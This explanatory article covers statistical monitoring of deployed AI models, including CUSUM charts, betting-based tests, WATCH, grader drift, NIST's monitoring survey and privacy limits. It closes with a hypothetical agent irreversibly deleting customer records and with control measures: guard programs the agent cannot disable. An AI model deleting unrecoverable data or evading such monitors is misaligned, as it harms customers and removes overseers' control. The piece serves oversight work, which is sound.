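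A company that can investigate false alarms cheaply may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false, called the false discovery rate, instead of the chance of any false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes methods for doing this. Guaranteeing such a limit forever can make the worst detection delays unacceptably long, so a newer criterion requires it only for a limited time.

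Programs can also help choose the segments. The method in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) extracts subgroups from the training data and compares each one's performance in a reference period with its performance later. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that searches for subgroups with large accuracy losses and then tests which variables explain those losses. Such methods can only use what the company records, so they can't isolate sessions resumed after an hour if the records leave out how long each session was idle.

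### The CUSUM chart

A daily threshold ignores evidence from earlier days. Seven flags on each of three successive days would be very suspicious, but would never reach a threshold of eight. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here xₜ is the number of flags on day t, and k is 3, a value between the healthy and faulty averages. The company investigates when the total S reaches a threshold h. The chart subtracts 1.5 on average on a healthy day, which keeps the total near zero, and adds about 1.5 on a day with the fault. If h is 6 and the segment produces 4, 5, 2, 6 and 4 flags on successive days, the totals are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 6, and the alarm comes on the fifth day even though no single day had eight flags.

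The table compares the three rules for the 200 segments, assuming that flags occur independently.

| Rule | Average wait to detect the fault | False alarms across all segments |
|---|---|---|
| Five flags in a day | 2 days | Nearly 4 a day |
| Eight flags in a day | 12 days | About 1 a month |
| CUSUM with h = 6 | 5 days | About 1 a month |

CUSUM therefore cuts the wait by more than half without adding false alarms. But if only 1,000 requests could be graded a day, each segment would get five instead of 300, and collecting the same evidence would take about nine months.

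### Tests that allow repeated looks

Testing a single segment repeatedly also causes false alarms. If a company runs an ordinary test on fresh data every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Li tried a common industry practice in which engineers repeat an ordinary test on a rolling window each time a new observation arrives. It raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed.

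Dividing the permitted 5% among all the looks solves this problem but makes detection slow. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) examined one scheme that would give the first look 3% and the thirtieth only 0.003%. The scheme wastes evidence because it ignores the overlap between successive looks.

Anytime-valid tests avoid the waste. A simple one works like a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each graded request from a segment, at odds that would be fair if the segment were healthy. Each flag multiplies the gambler's money by 3, and each request without a flag multiplies it by about 0.99. In a healthy segment, where 0.5% of requests get flags, these gains and losses balance on average:

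0.005 × 3 + 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 1.

The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. A company that sets its alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks the results.

If the segment has the fault from the start, the gambler's money typically grows about sevenfold a day and reaches the $20 threshold in a day and a half. To search 200 segments, the company raises the threshold 200-fold to $4,000, which takes only about four days to reach.

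This test is much slower if the fault begins later. After 30 healthy days, the gambler has typically lost almost everything and needs about three weeks just to get back to $1. CUSUM avoids this because its total never falls below zero. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of them does. With either method, the company gives up the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never occur, and can only set the average time between false alarms.

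*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that change detection should become a central tool for deployed language models, for instance to catch abrupt changes in which requests a model refuses.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether a change does harm. Their method works as follows:

1. Before release, the developer measures the model's error rate on labelled cases and calculates an upper bound U on the true rate.
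2. The developer chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase it is willing to ignore.
3. After release, it updates a lower bound Lₜ on the live error rate as correct answers arrive. The bound is valid at all times, so the developer can check it after every case.
4. It raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of 1,000 cases wrong before release. In one of the researchers' simulations, a sample of this size added about 2.5 points of uncertainty, which would make U 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the developer raises an alarm once it is confident that the live error rate exceeds 17.5%. A rise to 25% will eventually trigger the alarm, but a rise to 16% probably never will, even though it exceeds the developer's tolerance. Labelling more cases before release would reduce the uncertainty and lower the 17.5% threshold. Larger increases also take less time to detect on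 average, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method.

The researchers tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits. They blurred some images, drew zigzags across others and moved the digit in others. Only moving the digit consistently reduced accuracy enough to raise an alarm, though to a person it probably looks like the least harmful of the three changes. A detector that measured only how different the images looked could easily have ranked the changes wrongly.

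When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since release. After a long period of good performance, that average can hide a recent decline. If a model's error rate is 10% for 300 days and then rises to 30%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 15%.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adapts to harmless changes. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, simplified to use only the patient's age. No alarm is needed if the hospital starts to treat more young adults, whose risk is easy to predict, but one is needed if it starts to treat patients much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children severely ill.

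WATCH ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler who bets on the ranks can expect no profit. If a separate test of the inputs alone finds that the patients have changed, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new patients. When this adjustment is enough, the ranks look random again and the gambler makes no profit.

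| Test on inputs | Test on errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A change in the patients that the method could adapt to |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change in the patients too extreme to adapt to |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change in how age relates to sepsis |

In an experiment with medical spending data, the researchers made a harmless change to the mix of people after 500 cases. Betting on ranks without the adjustment raised needless alarms, and WATCH avoided them. They also made harmful changes in three data sets. WATCH detected these after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. Betting on ranks without the adjustment was just as fast as WATCH, so the adjustment doesn't explain this speed. WATCH's advantage over the sequential test was much smaller when both methods ran in the form designed to detect changes.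 WATCH was then clearly faster on one data set, slightly faster on another and tied on the third.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if changes in the data don't depend on the order of past cases, a condition that early versions of the paper left out. WATCH also needs the true outcome of every case it ranks, and a hospital may not know for days whether a patient developed sepsis.

### Late labels, changing graders and dependent data

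Detecting a failure from labels takes at least as long as the labels take to arrive. If the support company learns about billing errors only from a monthly audit, up to 1,500 customers may get a wrong answer before the first evidence arrives.

A company can estimate the failure rate by combining many labels from a model grader with a few reliable labels from people. The grader's labels give a first estimate, and the cases that people also checked give a correction. Suppose the grader flags 3% of 10,000 requests. People check a random 500 of the 10,000 and find 12 failures, but the grader flagged 20 of those 500. The correction is (12 − 20)/500, or −1.6 points, so the estimated failure rate is 1.4%.

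Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a small question-answering language model in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. With one true label per step, the alarm came at about step 530. When they added 15 model-generated labels per step, the alarm came at about step 500, a modest gain. More accurate model graders made detection faster. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is higher than many companies would accept.

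The grader can also change. Many companies use another company's model as the grader, and the provider may update it without notice. If the grader becomes stricter, the product will seem to get worse. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and having the grader score them again at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these old answers, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced one version of a grader with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When a new prompt made the grader stricter, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

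Li carefully calibrated a detector similar to CUSUM, but it detected the version change in only 8% of runs. So although CUSUM did better than a daily threshold in the support example, it may not be the best choice for every kind of change.

Most of these tests also assume that cases are independent, and Pan and colleagues warn that dependence in a stream of data undermines simple tests for change. Suppose the 300 requests from a segment come from 30 customers, ten from each, and results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.3. The requests then give only about as much information as 81 independent ones. Eight flags in one day might all come from one unusual customer. The simplest remedy is to grade only one request per customer.

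### NIST's survey of the field

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed the obstacles to monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and it divides monitoring into six categories.

| Category | Question | Examples of gaps and barriers |
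|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable labels; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
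| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Few organisations track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

Some problems affect every category. Participants said the field lacks trusted standards for monitoring methods and companies have little incentive to report incidents or share data. They also mentioned the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff. One participant warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, which would make complaints look more typical than they are.

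NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from March 2026, lists how often to monitor among the open questions. The detection calculations above suggest part of an answer. A company can decide how many failures it would tolerate before an alarm, then calculate how often to check and how many cases to grade.

The survey records what participants and authors considered important, not how often each problem causes harm. Operational monitoring got relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers, yet several of the failures that Anthropic and Waymo described involved servers or the capacity to answer requests for help. Keller, Steed and Bergman also ask, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, how well tests before release predict behaviour afterwards. OpenAI has tried to find out by comparing its forecasts with live traffic.

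### Privacy and access to conversations

A company can detect a rise in failures from counts alone, but its engineers usually need to read some of the conversations to find the cause. At Anthropic, privacy controls limited this access and slowed the search for the three server bugs. Removing the controls would expose what people tell a chatbot about their health, money or families. Rao and colleagues add that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

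One compromise is to have a model grade conversations inside a protected system and show employees only totals. This works well for common failures, but rare ones may form groups so small that the totals identify people. If the support company hides every group with fewer than 100 conversations, its daily report will omit the agent's 50 failures. If it shows small groups, the time and a few details may identify a customer even without a name.

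The company can also ask the affected customers for permission to read their conversations. This is practical if a grader flags four or five requests a day in the failing segment, because engineers may need only a few examples to reproduce a fault. But people who have discussed something private are probably less likely to agree, so faults in those conversations will take longer to diagnose. Routine monitoring should rely on totals and consent. Access without consent is easier to defend when a delay could lead to deaths, if few employees have that access and the company records what they read.

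### Failures that monitoring finds too late

The number of failures before a repair is roughly

failures per day × (days to detect + days to repair).

If the support company detects the fault in five days and repairs it in two, about 350 customers will get a wrong answer. That is tolerable if the company can contact them and correct their bills.

A staged rollout can greatly reduce the number of customers the agent fails before the fault is detected, but detection takes longer. The CUSUM chart needs about 1,400 graded requests from the affected segment to detect the fault. If the new version handles 1% of traffic, it receives only 50 requests a day from that segment, so detection takes four weeks even if the company grades all of them. By then the agent will have failed only about 14 customers, compared with about 230 in a full release. A company that releases a new version every week can't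 wait four weeks.

Monitoring is least useful for rare failures that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's only copy of some records once in ten million requests. At a million requests a day, this happens about every ten days, so a day without an incident is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Even a perfect detector would raise the alarm after the records were gone, so it could only help prevent the next loss.

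Actions like this have to be checked before they take effect. Pan and colleagues recommend sending an agent's tool calls, requests for passwords and outgoing messages through a separate program that the agent can't switch off. Fixed rules in that program block clearly forbidden actions, while a monitor looks for sequences of ordinary steps that together don't fit the task. Depending on the risk, the program can record, pause or block an action, or ask a person to confirm it.

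Checks that can stop an agent's actions sometimes stop legitimate ones. If an agent processes 100,000 refunds a day and a check wrongly stops 0.5% of them, 500 customers a day will have to wait. A company can reduce these delays by letting small refunds through and correcting errors later, while still requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes anything it can't restore.
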